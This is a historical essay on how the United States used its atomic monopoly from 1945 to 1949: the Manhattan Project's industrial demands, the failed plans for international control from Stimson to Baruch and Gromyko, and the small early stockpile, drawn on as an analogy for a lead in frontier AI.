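# The American Nuclear Monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and What It Teaches About a Lead in AI

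## The four years of monopoly and what it means to squander a lead

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949. Its monopoly began with a test in the New Mexico desert, three weeks before an American bomber destroyed Hiroshima, and ended with a Soviet test in Kazakhstan that the Americans named Joe-1, after Joseph Stalin. In those four years the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international body, went on making bombs for itself, and slid into the Cold War with its former ally. People still argue about whether it used the time well.

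People who plan for advanced AI study these years because they expect one company or country to be in a similar position, holding a dangerous capability with limited time to act before others reach it. The leader in AI is whoever has the best *frontier model*, an AI model among the most capable at a given date. The lead can end when a rival matches that model or when somebody publishes an equally capable *open-weight model*, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download and run. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, treats the American case as easier to forecast than the AI one, since Washington had one rival to watch and one technology, which it already fully understood.

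### What a bomb required in 1945

An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy nuclei. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and a couple of neutrons that can split other nuclei. This chain reaction sustains itself if there is enough of the right material, an amount called the critical mass. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The isotope that can, uranium-235, makes up about one part in 140, and most of the difficulty of building the bomb came from that scarcity.

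So a bomb project needed a lot of ore. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Energy Department's history of the wartime programme, mentions 1,200 tons of high-grade ore stored on Staten Island in 1942, with more to come from Canada and the Colorado Plateau. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project, then tried to secure everybody else's supply too. By Gordin's account, his Combined Development Trust cornered 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. But few people had prospected for uranium before the war, when its main use was as a yellow pigment, and it later turned out to be reasonably plentiful.

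The next step was to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so engineers had to exploit their slight difference in weight. In the electromagnetic method, a magnet bends a stream of charged uranium atoms, the lighter ones a little more sharply, so that the two isotopes land in different collectors. A single instrument of the 1940 type would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram. The Army therefore built the equipment on an enormous scale at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets because copper was short. In gaseous diffusion, pumps push a uranium gas against a barrier with millions of microscopic holes per square inch. The lighter molecules get through slightly more often, and a long cascade repeats the step until the small gains add up. Neither process delivered on schedule, and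 in the winter of 1944–45 the operators ended up combining both with a third, which used heat, and passing partly enriched uranium from one plant to another.

Another route to a bomb avoided enrichment by using plutonium. In a nuclear reactor, which the wartime scientists called a pile, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns by stages into plutonium-239. Plutonium splits even more readily than uranium-235, and because it is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium. Radiation forced the operators to do this chemistry by remote control behind concrete. The first full-scale reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, started up on 27 September 1944 but had shut down by the following evening because xenon, a by-product of fission, was absorbing the neutrons. Gosling credits engineers from the chemical firm DuPont with saving the reactor, because they had built in extra fuel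 tubes despite objections from scientists who thought the engineers too cautious. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, received its first plutonium on 2 February 1945. Even with both routes running, there was not enough enriched uranium and plutonium for the first bombs until the middle of 1945, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*

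A bomb needs a mechanism as well as *fissile material*, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains its chain reaction. The designers had to keep the material below its critical mass until the chosen moment, then assemble it before stray neutrons set it off early. For uranium they used a gun that fired one piece into another, and they trusted it enough to drop the bomb without a test. Reactor-made plutonium contains some plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously, and in a gun these would have set off the reaction early and melted the two pieces before they met. Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun in July 1944 and turned to implosion, a design nobody trusted without a test, in which a shell of explosives squeezes a ball of plutonium from all sides at once until it goes critical.

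Finally, the United States needed a way to deliver the bomb. The Hiroshima bomb weighed 9,700 pounds and the Nagasaki bomb about 10,000, and B-29 bombers carried both from the Pacific island of Tinian, more than 1,500 miles from Hiroshima. The Army Air Force had started practice drops in September 1944, before anyone could guarantee a working weapon. By the end of the war Groves had spent about $2.2 billion on the whole project, which employed some 130,000 people at its peak.

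Some of these ingredients were easier to keep secret than others. Physicists around the world learned of fission in early 1939, and the US government published a general technical account, the Smyth Report, on 12 August 1945, three days after Nagasaki. A foreign scientist could learn a good deal from the report, but his country would still need plants like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the ore to supply them. Gordin finds that physicists tended to think of the physics as the secret of the bomb, and not much of a secret, while engineers like Groves thought the secret was the industry. How long people expected the monopoly to last depended a great deal on which view they held.

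### From Trinity to Joe-1

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity: the first atomic explosion, a plutonium implosion device, in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima (uranium) and Nagasaki (plutonium) |
| 14 August 1945 | Japan surrenders |
| 14 June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan for international control to the United Nations |
| July 1946 | The United States sets off two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific |
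| 1 August 1946 | President Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, which puts the programme under civilians |
| 31 December 1946 | The Soviet Union abstains in the UN vote on the Baruch Plan |
| 1 January 1947 | The civilian Atomic Energy Commission takes over from the Army |
| Spring 1948 | American testing resumes |
| 29 August 1949 | Joe-1: the first Soviet atomic test |
| 23 September 1949 | Truman announces the Soviet explosion |

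The time from Trinity to Joe-1 was 4 years, 1 month and 13 days, or 1,505 days, a little longer than the three and a half years Gordin gives for the American project. The two explosions were similar in size. Gosling puts Trinity at about 18.6 kilotons of TNT, and a chronology from the Ford Library gives an estimate of 10 to 20 kilotons for Joe-1.

Washington briefly continued to believe in its monopoly after losing it. On 9 September, eleven days after the Soviet test, the director of central intelligence, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific. As the archivist William Burr recounts, Hillenkoetter was unsure of the cause but listed an atomic explosion in Asia as his first hypothesis. Truman told the public two weeks later. The Soviet government had kept quiet about its success and confirmed it only the day after Truman's statement, according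 to George Mason University Libraries' *Ever Present Fear of Atomic Attack and Atomic Energy*.

The four years and some weeks run from the first American test to the first Soviet test. The figure would differ for other capabilities, so *catch-up time*, the time a follower takes to reach a capability after the leader has reached it, means little without a stated capability. Gordin calls this the problem of specification. To "have the bomb" might mean knowing how to make one, running a reactor, exploding a device, owning a sizeable stockpile, or being able to hit American cities, and a country reaches these at quite different dates. In August 1949 the Soviet Union could explode a device but had not yet built up a stockpile, so the American advantage in numbers lasted years longer than the monopoly.

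### Three uses of a lead

A *lead* is the time between when one party gets a capability and when a rival or the public gets it. The party that holds the lead can bargain, offering to share, limit or give up the capability in return for something it wants. It can coerce the other side, either by threatening it openly or by leaving it to infer the threat. Or it can prepare for the end of the lead.

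American officials had touched on all of these before Hiroshima. On 6 June 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, briefed Truman on the views of the Interim Committee, the group advising on atomic policy. Its members generally favoured international agreements with inspection and, failing that, making as much fissile material as possible while the country was ahead. Truman and Stimson also thought they might later trade technical information for Soviet concessions. During the Potsdam conference with Stalin, Stimson wrote in his diary that Groves's report on the Trinity test had left Truman "tremendously pepped up", and according to Gosling the news made the president more resistant to Soviet demands in Turkey and the Mediterranean. Nobody at Potsdam made threats with the bomb, so this was at most a very mild form of coercion. Groves, who had built the Pentagon, also touched on preparation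 when he remarked in the same report that he no longer thought the building safe from atomic attack.

Each use of the lead has its own *window*, the part of the lead during which that use is still possible and worthwhile. The window for bargaining ought to be widest early on, since a rival will concede less for a promise about the bomb as it gets closer to having its own, though a rival that is far behind may also suspect that the bargain is meant to keep it there. The window for coercion can be widest later, because coercion requires available weapons, aircraft and bases within range, and an opponent who believes the threat, and the American stockpile was small for much of the period. Preparation needs nothing from the rival, but it is slow. If a shelter programme takes three years to build and the lead lasts four, the government must decide in the first year, when the danger looks most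 remote.

The uses can also conflict. One Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan was that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to force the plan on others. This was partly a debating point, but it is hard for a country to offer to give up a weapon while still relying on it for leverage.

### When a lead counts as squandered

A lead should be called squandered only if a better use of it was feasible at the time, given what people knew or could have known. This test is stricter and fairer than judging in hindsight, when the date the lead ended is known. Anyone who makes the charge therefore has to name the better use and say who could have carried it out and when.

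Whether a policy was feasible depended on politics as well as engineering. If Truman had offered to destroy the American bombs first and negotiate the controls afterwards, which is roughly what Moscow asked for, he would have had to persuade officials in Washington who, as Gosling describes it, saw Soviet troops as a threat to eastern Europe while their own conventional forces were rapidly demobilising. That does not settle whether he should have made the offer, but any argument that he should have needs to address it.

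The record of what people knew is fairly good. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two senior science administrators of the war, told Stimson in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. In June 1945 the Interim Committee, after hearing from the industrialists who had built the plants, settled on a lead of three to ten years in production facilities. Winston Churchill, by then out of office, gave the United States "at least three and perhaps four years" in a speech of 16 August 1945, preserved in ibiblio's *Where Do We Stand?* (1945), and he wanted the time used to remake relations between nations. Joe-1 came four years and thirteen days after that speech. The near match deserves only limited weight, because he was talking about how soon others could overtake the Americans, which is a higher bar than a first test, and many other people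 guessed far worse. Still, nobody in authority could claim to have expected the monopoly to be permanent. Truman himself, in the announcement kept by the Truman Library (1949), said that the development of the bomb by other nations "was to be expected". Officials can fairly claim ignorance only of the date, and only to the extent that they could not have estimated it better.

An attempt to use the lead can fail without having been a waste. The Manhattan Project made many bets that failed but were sensible given what anyone could have known when the work began. In May 1942 its scientific leaders could not tell which of four methods would produce fissile material soonest, so they recommended pursuing all four. They dropped one of the four, the centrifuge, that November, and the project abandoned the plutonium gun in 1944. The Baruch Plan should be judged the same way. Its failure is not evidence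 that the United States squandered its lead unless someone can identify other terms, available to Truman in 1946, that had a better chance of success.

A government can also squander a lead without visibly failing, and this is harder to spot. If it never decides what it will do after a rival tests a bomb, it has no failed plan to point to, yet it may have wasted more than a government that tried something and lost. Squandering is also easier to judge for some uses of a lead than for others. We can more easily judge whether the United States could have prepared for a Soviet bomb, which depended almost entirely on Americans, than what Stalin would have accepted or yielded to, which depends on his thinking and on papers in Moscow.

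## 1945 to 1948: the attempt at international control

At Potsdam in July 1945, Henry Stimson gave Truman an unofficial paper advising him to go slowly in sharing anything until the Soviet Union had put its own constitution into practice. Stimson wanted the government to keep asking how the American "head-start in X", meaning the bomb, could help bring that about. By September he had given up on the idea. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) told the president that the Russians would resent any demand for internal change so much that it would make an agreement less likely.

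Stimson proposed a direct offer to the Soviet Union. The United States would stop improving and making bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. It would impound the bombs it already had if all three governments agreed never to use one in war without the consent of the other two. It might also share later commercial uses of atomic energy. Stimson wanted to make the offer with British backing and bring in France, China and the United Nations only afterwards, because he thought the Soviets would not take a conference full of small countries seriously.

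He saw this as a gamble with unequal stakes. If the Americans trusted the Soviets and were wrong, Soviet bombs might arrive "a little sooner". If they went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet suspicion would grow and the two countries might never reach the agreement they would need once both were armed. He put the Soviet bomb four to twenty years away and thought the date mattered less than relations between the two countries when it came. His argument assumes that Soviet conduct depended a good deal on American conduct, and his main support for that was a maxim about making men trustworthy by trusting them. The memorandum also proposes no inspectors and no penalty for cheating. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these years for Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call the proposed covenant ill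 thought-out.

### The autumn of 1945

The cabinet discussed the question on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. OSTI's *Search for a Policy on International Control, 1945*, an Energy Department history, describes the cabinet as unenthusiastic, but the notes in Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) show that six of those present agreed with Stimson outright and a seventh agreed but wanted to wait six months. Fred Vinson, the Treasury Secretary, led the opposition. He asked whether the country should give everything and receive nothing, and the Attorney General, Tom Clark, wanted to go on carrying a big stick.

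It is not clear what Stimson's supporters were agreeing to, though. According to the notes, Stimson told them that the secret of the bomb "will give itself away", and they then argued about sharing information. Truman narrowed the subject further, to an exchange of scientific knowledge. Nobody in the notes discusses the offer to stop making bombs, which was the central proposal in Stimson's memorandum. Patterson backed Stimson a few days later in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, where he had to point out that the plan did not involve telling the Russians how to make the weapon.

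Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, argued in a memorandum to Truman that secrecy was futile and dangerous, since foreign scientists already knew the theory. James Forrestal, the Navy Secretary, wrote advising Truman to wait or, failing that, to take the matter to the UN Security Council. Both documents are in the *Papers of Harry S Truman, President's Secretary's Files*.

Truman told Stimson that he agreed with him, but he did not follow his advice. In a message to Congress on 3 October, he called for international arrangements to renounce the bomb and named Britain and Canada as the countries to talk to first. Time's *International Heads Up* treated his admission that the essential theory was "already widely known" as the most important part of the message. On 8 October he told reporters that the United States would not share the engineering details. In polls in late September,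 about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned had opposed sharing atomic secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe add that 90 per cent of the public thought the country could not keep the secret for long.

Meanwhile, Secretary of State James Byrnes had tried to use the bomb to coerce the Soviets. He went to the London conference of foreign ministers in September believing that it would make them easier to deal with. Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, jokingly asked whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and the conference ended with little progress. According to OSTI, Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic tool. He was also reluctant to negotiate about it, and in October he told colleagues that he would urge Truman to procrastinate.

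The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, was due in Washington in mid-November, so Byrnes needed a policy. A week before the meeting, he asked Vannevar Bush to write one. Bush proposed moving in stages. Nations would open their laboratories to foreign scientists, then exchange practical information and accept inspectors, and finally agree to use atomic energy only for peace. Byrnes asked what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves replied that it should keep making fissile material for now, then announce at a suitable point that it would make no more bombs and store the material in bars. In their letter, they reckoned that the country would lose only the ability to use the material without "a period of preparation". This would give other countries time by making a surprise attack harder to launch.

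On 15 November the American, British and Canadian leaders issued a declaration based on Bush's plan and called for a United Nations commission to work out the details. Stalin agreed to such a commission in Moscow in December, and the General Assembly set it up in January 1946. Stimson had warned against this route, but Byrnes liked it, according to OSTI, because it spared him from dealing with the Soviets directly on matters of substance. American officials already disagreed about the order of the stages. Byrnes left key passages on it out of the proposal he presented in Moscow and had to restore them after Truman objected.

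### Secrecy becomes law

While diplomats prepared to discuss sharing atomic knowledge, Congress was working on a law to restrict it. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill in December 1945 to put the atomic programme under civilian control, and his first version allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946 the press reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which the three leaders had already known about when they met in November. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* traces the effect on the bill, in which a section headed "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August, anyone who passed on "restricted data" could face the death penalty. The category covered civilian as well as military information.

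Britain was among the first countries affected. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and the British government had expected the partnership to continue, but the American government took the view that the Act overrode the wartime agreements. In January 1947, with no agreement in sight at the United Nations, the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb. The Act also weakened the American negotiating position with the Soviet Union, because information was the easiest thing for the United States to offer and the president could no longer promise it freely. Brown judges that the Act shaped American foreign policy on atomic energy for as long as there was no international agreement.

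### A breathing spell

In *The Absolute Weapon*, Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946) at Yale argued for modest, patient diplomacy. They were among the first to work through the politics of the bomb, and they circulated a draft that February. In the third chapter, *The Atomic Bomb and Soviet-American Relations*, Wolfers doubted that the bomb was directly to blame for the quarrels between Washington and Moscow. He also doubted that the monopoly could secure anything large, such as immediate guarantees against the future dangers of atomic power. He thought it gave the world a "breathing spell" in which to prepare agreements for the day when more than one country had the bomb, and that trying to obstruct the Soviets on the way to parity would only increase the danger.

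His colleague William Fox, who wrote the chapter on control, explained why the monopoly gave the Americans little bargaining power. Other countries already had some protection against the bomb, because its only owner was tired of war and had no plans to attack anyone. They would gain little from a treaty that barred them from building bombs unless the Americans also gave something up, by reducing their stockpile, handing it over or perhaps even destroying the plants. Fox thought the Americans might be more willing to make such concessions later, and that another country might be more willing to accept controls once it had a bomb of its own to trade.

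If Fox was right, the best time to bargain could come after the monopoly ended. Officials in Washington took the opposite view in a paper written after the Moscow meeting and printed by the State Department. They warned that American pre-eminence "will wane with the passage of time", so the country should do everything it could before others had weapons. An early treaty could have prevented a Soviet arsenal, while a late one could only limit it. That explains why Americans would want an early treaty, but it doesn't address Fox's question of what Moscow would accept.

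### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. They recruited a board of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos. Most people working on the plan knew almost nothing about atomic energy, so Oppenheimer taught them and then wrote much of it. The group finished in March.

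The consultants first rejected a treaty that relied on inspection. Under such a treaty, each country would promise not to make bombs but keep running its own mines, enrichment plants and reactors, while inspectors watched for diverted material. An enrichment plant works much the same way whether its owner wants fuel or bombs, so inspectors would have to look for small discrepancies or guess at intentions. Frederick Dunn had shown in the introduction to the Yale volume that the more states kept the agreement, the more a single cheat stood to gain, because it alone would be armed. If inspection were the only safeguard, it would have to be practically infallible. Every government would also have to believe it was, or a suspicious one might begin secret production as a precaution.

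The consultants proposed that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the dangerous activities. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, from the mines to the refineries, and run the plants that made fissile material, including Oak Ridge and Hanford. It would have its own reactors and laboratories, and would do research on weapons as well as on peaceful uses. Governments could do safe work under the Authority's licence and inspection, such as running power plants on fuel it supplied. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, an article from Los Alamos, explains that the consultants wanted a research body and not just a police force because people who only enforced the rules would fall behind the science and fail to recognise a new threat.

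International ownership would also have made cheating easier to spot. Williams (2005) explains in *The Quick and the Dead* that any government with its own enrichment plant would be in clear violation, so inspectors would not need to work out what the plant was for. A government could instead seize the Authority's plants on its territory, but it could hardly do that in secret, and it would still have to make the bombs. The consultants wanted the plants spread among countries in a "strategic balance" so that if the system collapsed, no country would start far ahead. Wolfers had written that if the United Nations owned the American plants but left them in America, nobody would believe that the United States would leave them alone in a war.

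The scheme's technical weakness was its reliance on what Oppenheimer called denaturing. He hoped that adding an isotope that chemistry could not remove would make reactor fuel useless for bombs, so that countries could run power plants safely. The report conceded that someone with enough skill and equipment could remove the added isotope. Groves and a number of scientists attacked the idea soon after publication, and experience has not borne it out. Without denaturing, power plants would again have been classed as dangerous, leaving very little for national governments to run.

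Controlling the ore seemed more practical in 1946 than it does now, because nobody yet knew how plentiful uranium was. Under the consultants' plan, the United States would begin a phased handover once the Authority existed, but the plan did not settle whether the existing American bombs would then go to the United Nations or be scrapped. Zaidi and Dafoe think the consultants probably left this open deliberately, because either answer would have lost them supporters.

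### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present an American plan at the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and secured the power to change it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it had to choose between world peace and world destruction, and presented a plan that differed from the report in several ways.

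Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which could include atomic attack. He also wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto on atomic matters, so that the Soviet Union could not block its own punishment. The process would begin with a survey of raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union, and the United States would dispose of its bombs only when the controls were in place. In Zaidi and Dafoe's reading, his plan also returned mining and refining to private companies under licence, although Williams lists uranium mining among the things Baruch's Authority would own.

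Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that put disarmament first. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, two committees under the Security Council would oversee the agreement, and the veto would stay. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians do not think Moscow expected the Americans to accept.

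| Proposal | What happens to American bombs | What the Soviet Union does | Protection against cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimson, September 1945 | Impounded, by three-power agreement | Stops work at the same time | None specified |
| Bush, November 1945 | Converted to peaceful use in the last stage | Opens laboratories, later admits inspectors | UN inspection from the second stage |
| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Phased handover once the Authority exists | Gives up mines and dangerous plants | International ownership, with licences and inspection |
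| Baruch, June 1946 | Scrapped after controls are working | Accepts a survey of its resources at the start | Sanctions without a veto |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | Destroyed within three months | Promises not to make or use bombs | National laws, with the veto kept |

In July, while both plans were under discussion, the United States set off two atomic bombs at Bikini. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the tests to rivalry between the armed services, each of which wanted a larger part in atomic warfare, rather than to a desire to send Moscow a message. The Soviets had no particular reason to interpret them that way. The tests also showed how little the talks restrained either side, since both governments continued their weapons programmes throughout.

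The veto came to dominate the argument, though it probably mattered very little. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction was war, and no UN vote could prevent or compel one. Henry Wallace, the Commerce Secretary, made the same point publicly in September. But Baruch had told Americans that his position on the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise. In October Molotov arrived in New York sounding conciliatory, then attacked both the plan and Baruch before the General Assembly.

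On 31 December the UN commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so the vote amounted to a defeat. Talks dragged on without result. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer himself was asking Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to withdraw from the talks, and that August the diplomat George Kennan called them worthless.

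### Who would have to go first

Much of the disagreement was about the order in which each side would make concessions. If the Soviet Union had accepted the survey in Baruch's plan and the United States had then walked out, the Americans would have kept their bombs and plants and also learned what uranium the Soviets had and perhaps how far their research had progressed. The Soviets would have gained nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could abandon the process with little loss after the stage that hurt the Soviets most. Wallace compared it to a card game in which the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

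Gromyko's proposed sequence would have shifted the danger to the United States. If the Americans had scrapped their bombs within three months and the Soviets had gone on working in secret, the Soviet Union could have become the only nuclear power. The United States would have kept its experts and probably its plants, so it could eventually have rebuilt its arsenal, but it would have been vulnerable until then.

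The usual remedy is to break a large exchange into small simultaneous ones, so that neither side risks much at any step. Bush's stages were an attempt at this, but it was difficult in 1946 because the two countries had such different things to trade. The Americans could dismantle a bomb and later build another, but the Soviets could never make the location of a mine or a plant secret again after revealing it. They were the weaker country and expected a possible war, in which an enemy could use those locations to choose targets.

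Zaidi and Dafoe identify a harder problem behind this one, drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare. Inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal enough to endanger the other. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given Washington the information it needed without looking like a mortal threat to Stalin's government. Better stages would not have solved this problem, and the Acheson-Lilienthal report made it worse, since under its plan foreigners would have owned and run mines inside the Soviet Union.

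### Why the talks failed

One explanation for the failure is Baruch's terms. Summerscales reports that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report but rejected the Baruch Plan immediately. Oppenheimer later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" and regretted that the United States had never approached the Soviet leadership at the highest level. The historian Shane Maddock is harsher, arguing that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda.

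The Soviet counter-proposal, however, included no international ownership and left enforcement to each state's own courts. If Baruch's added terms had been the main obstacle, it would probably have resembled the original report, without the sanctions. Gromyko was making an opening bid, so this is not conclusive, but it suggests that Moscow objected to international ownership, which Baruch had inherited from the report, at least as much as to the terms he had added.

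A second explanation is that Stalin had ordered his own bomb soon after Hiroshima, before there was any American plan to reject. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think he was unlikely to have agreed to any form of international control. Two historians they cite, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, treat Soviet diplomacy as largely Stalin's personal decision and find that he saw foreign access to his country as a basic danger. Williams writes that Stalin was "close to achieving" a bomb when he refused, but that overstates his progress, since the first Soviet test came two years and eight months after the vote.

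Stalin's decision to build the bomb does not prove that he would have refused every offer. The Americans also built bombs while they negotiated, and a country may start a weapons programme partly to have something to trade. The consistency of the Soviet position is better evidence that he would have refused. Nobody has produced a Soviet proposal from these years that would have let in inspectors on terms any American government could have accepted. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that there is much less historical work on the Soviet side than on the American, and a document from Stalin's files could still change this conclusion.

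Plenty of evidence supports the third explanation, that the Americans did not much want a deal. Baruch remarked that America could get what it wanted if it insisted, because "we've got it and they haven't". According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians largely conclude that he and his team preferred no agreement to one with real concessions, and thought that without an agreement the United States would stay dominant for decades. Truman lost interest by mid-1946 as he came to see Soviet policy as aggressive, and after that his administration negotiated mainly for propaganda.

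This reluctance came partly from overestimating how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb. Groves was telling people it would take about twenty years, and a government that believed him had little reason to make concessions for a treaty in 1946. But according to an October 1945 record printed by the State Department, the scientists were "of one mind" that the secret would last only five to fifteen years. Even this estimate, which also proved too long, gave the government no good reason to wait.

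Williams blames both governments. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that the talks would have failed even without some of the causes. This seems right from June 1946 onward. Even with a warmer American delegation, Stalin would have had to accept inspectors. If he had been more trusting, the order of stages in Baruch's plan and the American public's alarm about spies would still have been obstacles.

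### Support, secrecy and cynicism

Zaidi and Dafoe also ask how such a radical plan got so far. No one proposed anything comparable for other weapons in the 1940s, and the obligations in the Acheson-Lilienthal report went well beyond those in the UN Charter. They credit widespread fear that the next war would wipe out cities, the damage the Second World War had done to faith in ordinary politics, the new institutions governments were already founding, and the campaigning of scientists who had suddenly become famous. Support for the plan was real but depended on these conditions. It fell sharply after the spy revelations of February 1946, and many of the scientists spent that year fighting over civilian control at home rather than examining the plans for international control.

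Zaidi and Dafoe find that some hard-headed officials backed the plan for cynical reasons. Some wanted to be seen answering a public demand and expected to blame Moscow when the talks failed. Byrnes wanted to keep atomic policy inside the State Department and away from Congress. Others supported the Baruch Plan because it risked so little. These officials were a minority of the plan's supporters but held much of the power, and they dropped it once it required concessions. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a radical plan may need such allies, but its advocates should not count on keeping them. They also suggest looking to departing officials for idealistic policies, since Stimson made his proposal as he was retiring. His case also shows the drawback, because he was gone the next day.

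They argue that secrecy did harm mainly by determining who could win an argument. Groves controlled the information, so he could tell opponents that they would agree with him if they knew what he knew. Bush and Conant expected the Soviets to catch up much sooner than Groves did, but the rules separating the parts of the project kept them from making their case freely. Even Truman said at one cabinet meeting, according to notes held at the Truman Library, that he did not know how many bombs the country had. In January 1946 military planners assumed a need for 196, but at the end of that year the country had about seven.

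This is good evidence that secrecy led to bad planning, but weaker evidence that it made the negotiations fail. A president who knew he had only a handful of bombs might have bargained harder for a treaty, or he might have hurried to build more. The authors warn against drawing too much from a single case and list ways in which AI differs, including that private companies develop it and that it is easier to copy.

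### Was there a better offer?

The obvious candidate for a better offer is the one Stimson wanted to make directly to Stalin in the autumn of 1945. It called for both sides to stop work on the bomb at the same time, which avoided the worst of the argument over who would go first. Six cabinet members clearly supported at least its general spirit, and Truman said he agreed. Polls showed that the public opposed sharing atomic secrets, but the proposal did not require Washington to reveal how to make a bomb. In October 1945, two-thirds of Americans told pollsters they would back an agreement among the powers never to use it.

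A proposal to halt bomb production would probably have failed anyway. Without inspection, each side would have had to trust the other's word, and the Soviet programme was already under way. If the Soviets had agreed and then cheated, the Americans would have lost production time while the Soviets narrowed the gap. If Stalin had rejected the proposal outright, the United States would have lost almost nothing, since it would have kept making bombs as it did anyway. Either way, the American government would have learned nine months earlier than it did whether the Soviets would discuss a halt at all.

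The evidence supports the charge that Truman's government was slow and never tried its easiest option, but not the larger charge that Truman threw away a deal. Baruch spoke 333 days after the Trinity test, when more than a fifth of the monopoly period had passed. By then the spy scandal had turned opinion against sharing, Congress was close to putting secrecy into law, and the administration was losing interest in an agreement. Within a year of the first explosion, the chance to make an offer that Americans would support had mostly passed, while the Soviet bomb was still three years away.

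## 1945 to 1950: the arsenal and the limits of atomic pressure

The United States kept building bombs while its diplomats talked at the United Nations, so it could still try to use the monopoly as a threat. But its arsenal was smaller than almost anyone supposed. In July 1947 military planners drew up an attack assuming they would have between 100 and 200 atomic bombs. The country had thirteen, all stored in pieces, and very few people knew how to assemble them.

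### The stockpile year by year

The U.S. government kept most of these numbers secret for decades. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) dates the official release to 1993, but the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* notes that the totals up to 1948 were already public. A second series, in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, is higher in every year.

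| Year | Official count | Built that year | Total yield (megatons) | Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 9.53 | 369 |

The two series are probably the same estimate, given for different points in the year. Each of Gartner's figures is the average of the official figures for that year and the next, rounded to a whole bomb, which is the result of estimating year-end totals from mid-year counts. Other evidence also suggests that the official counts were taken mid-year. In June 1948 there were components for about fifty plutonium bombs. Subtracting the two bombs exploded at Bikini in July 1946 from the official nine also gives about the number that Zaidi and Dafoe report for the end of that year, which is roughly seven.

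The United States had an estimated 170 to 200 bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first, and it had built nearly all of them in the previous two years. Their average yield rose only slightly, from about 20 kilotons in 1947 to about 25 in 1949.

### Why it stayed small

Plutonium was the main constraint. The Nagasaki bomb held about six kilograms, of which only about one split, and all the plutonium came from the reactors at Hanford. By 1946 the reactors were wearing out, because neutrons displaced carbon atoms in their graphite cores and made the graphite swell. The Army shut down the oldest of the three reactors that March to preserve it. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) describes Groves struggling to save the parts of the Manhattan Project he needed to make more fissile material.

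Hanford also supplied the polonium for the bomb's initiator, the small device that releases neutrons at the right instant. Polonium loses half its strength every 138 days, so without a working reactor even finished bombs would eventually have become useless.

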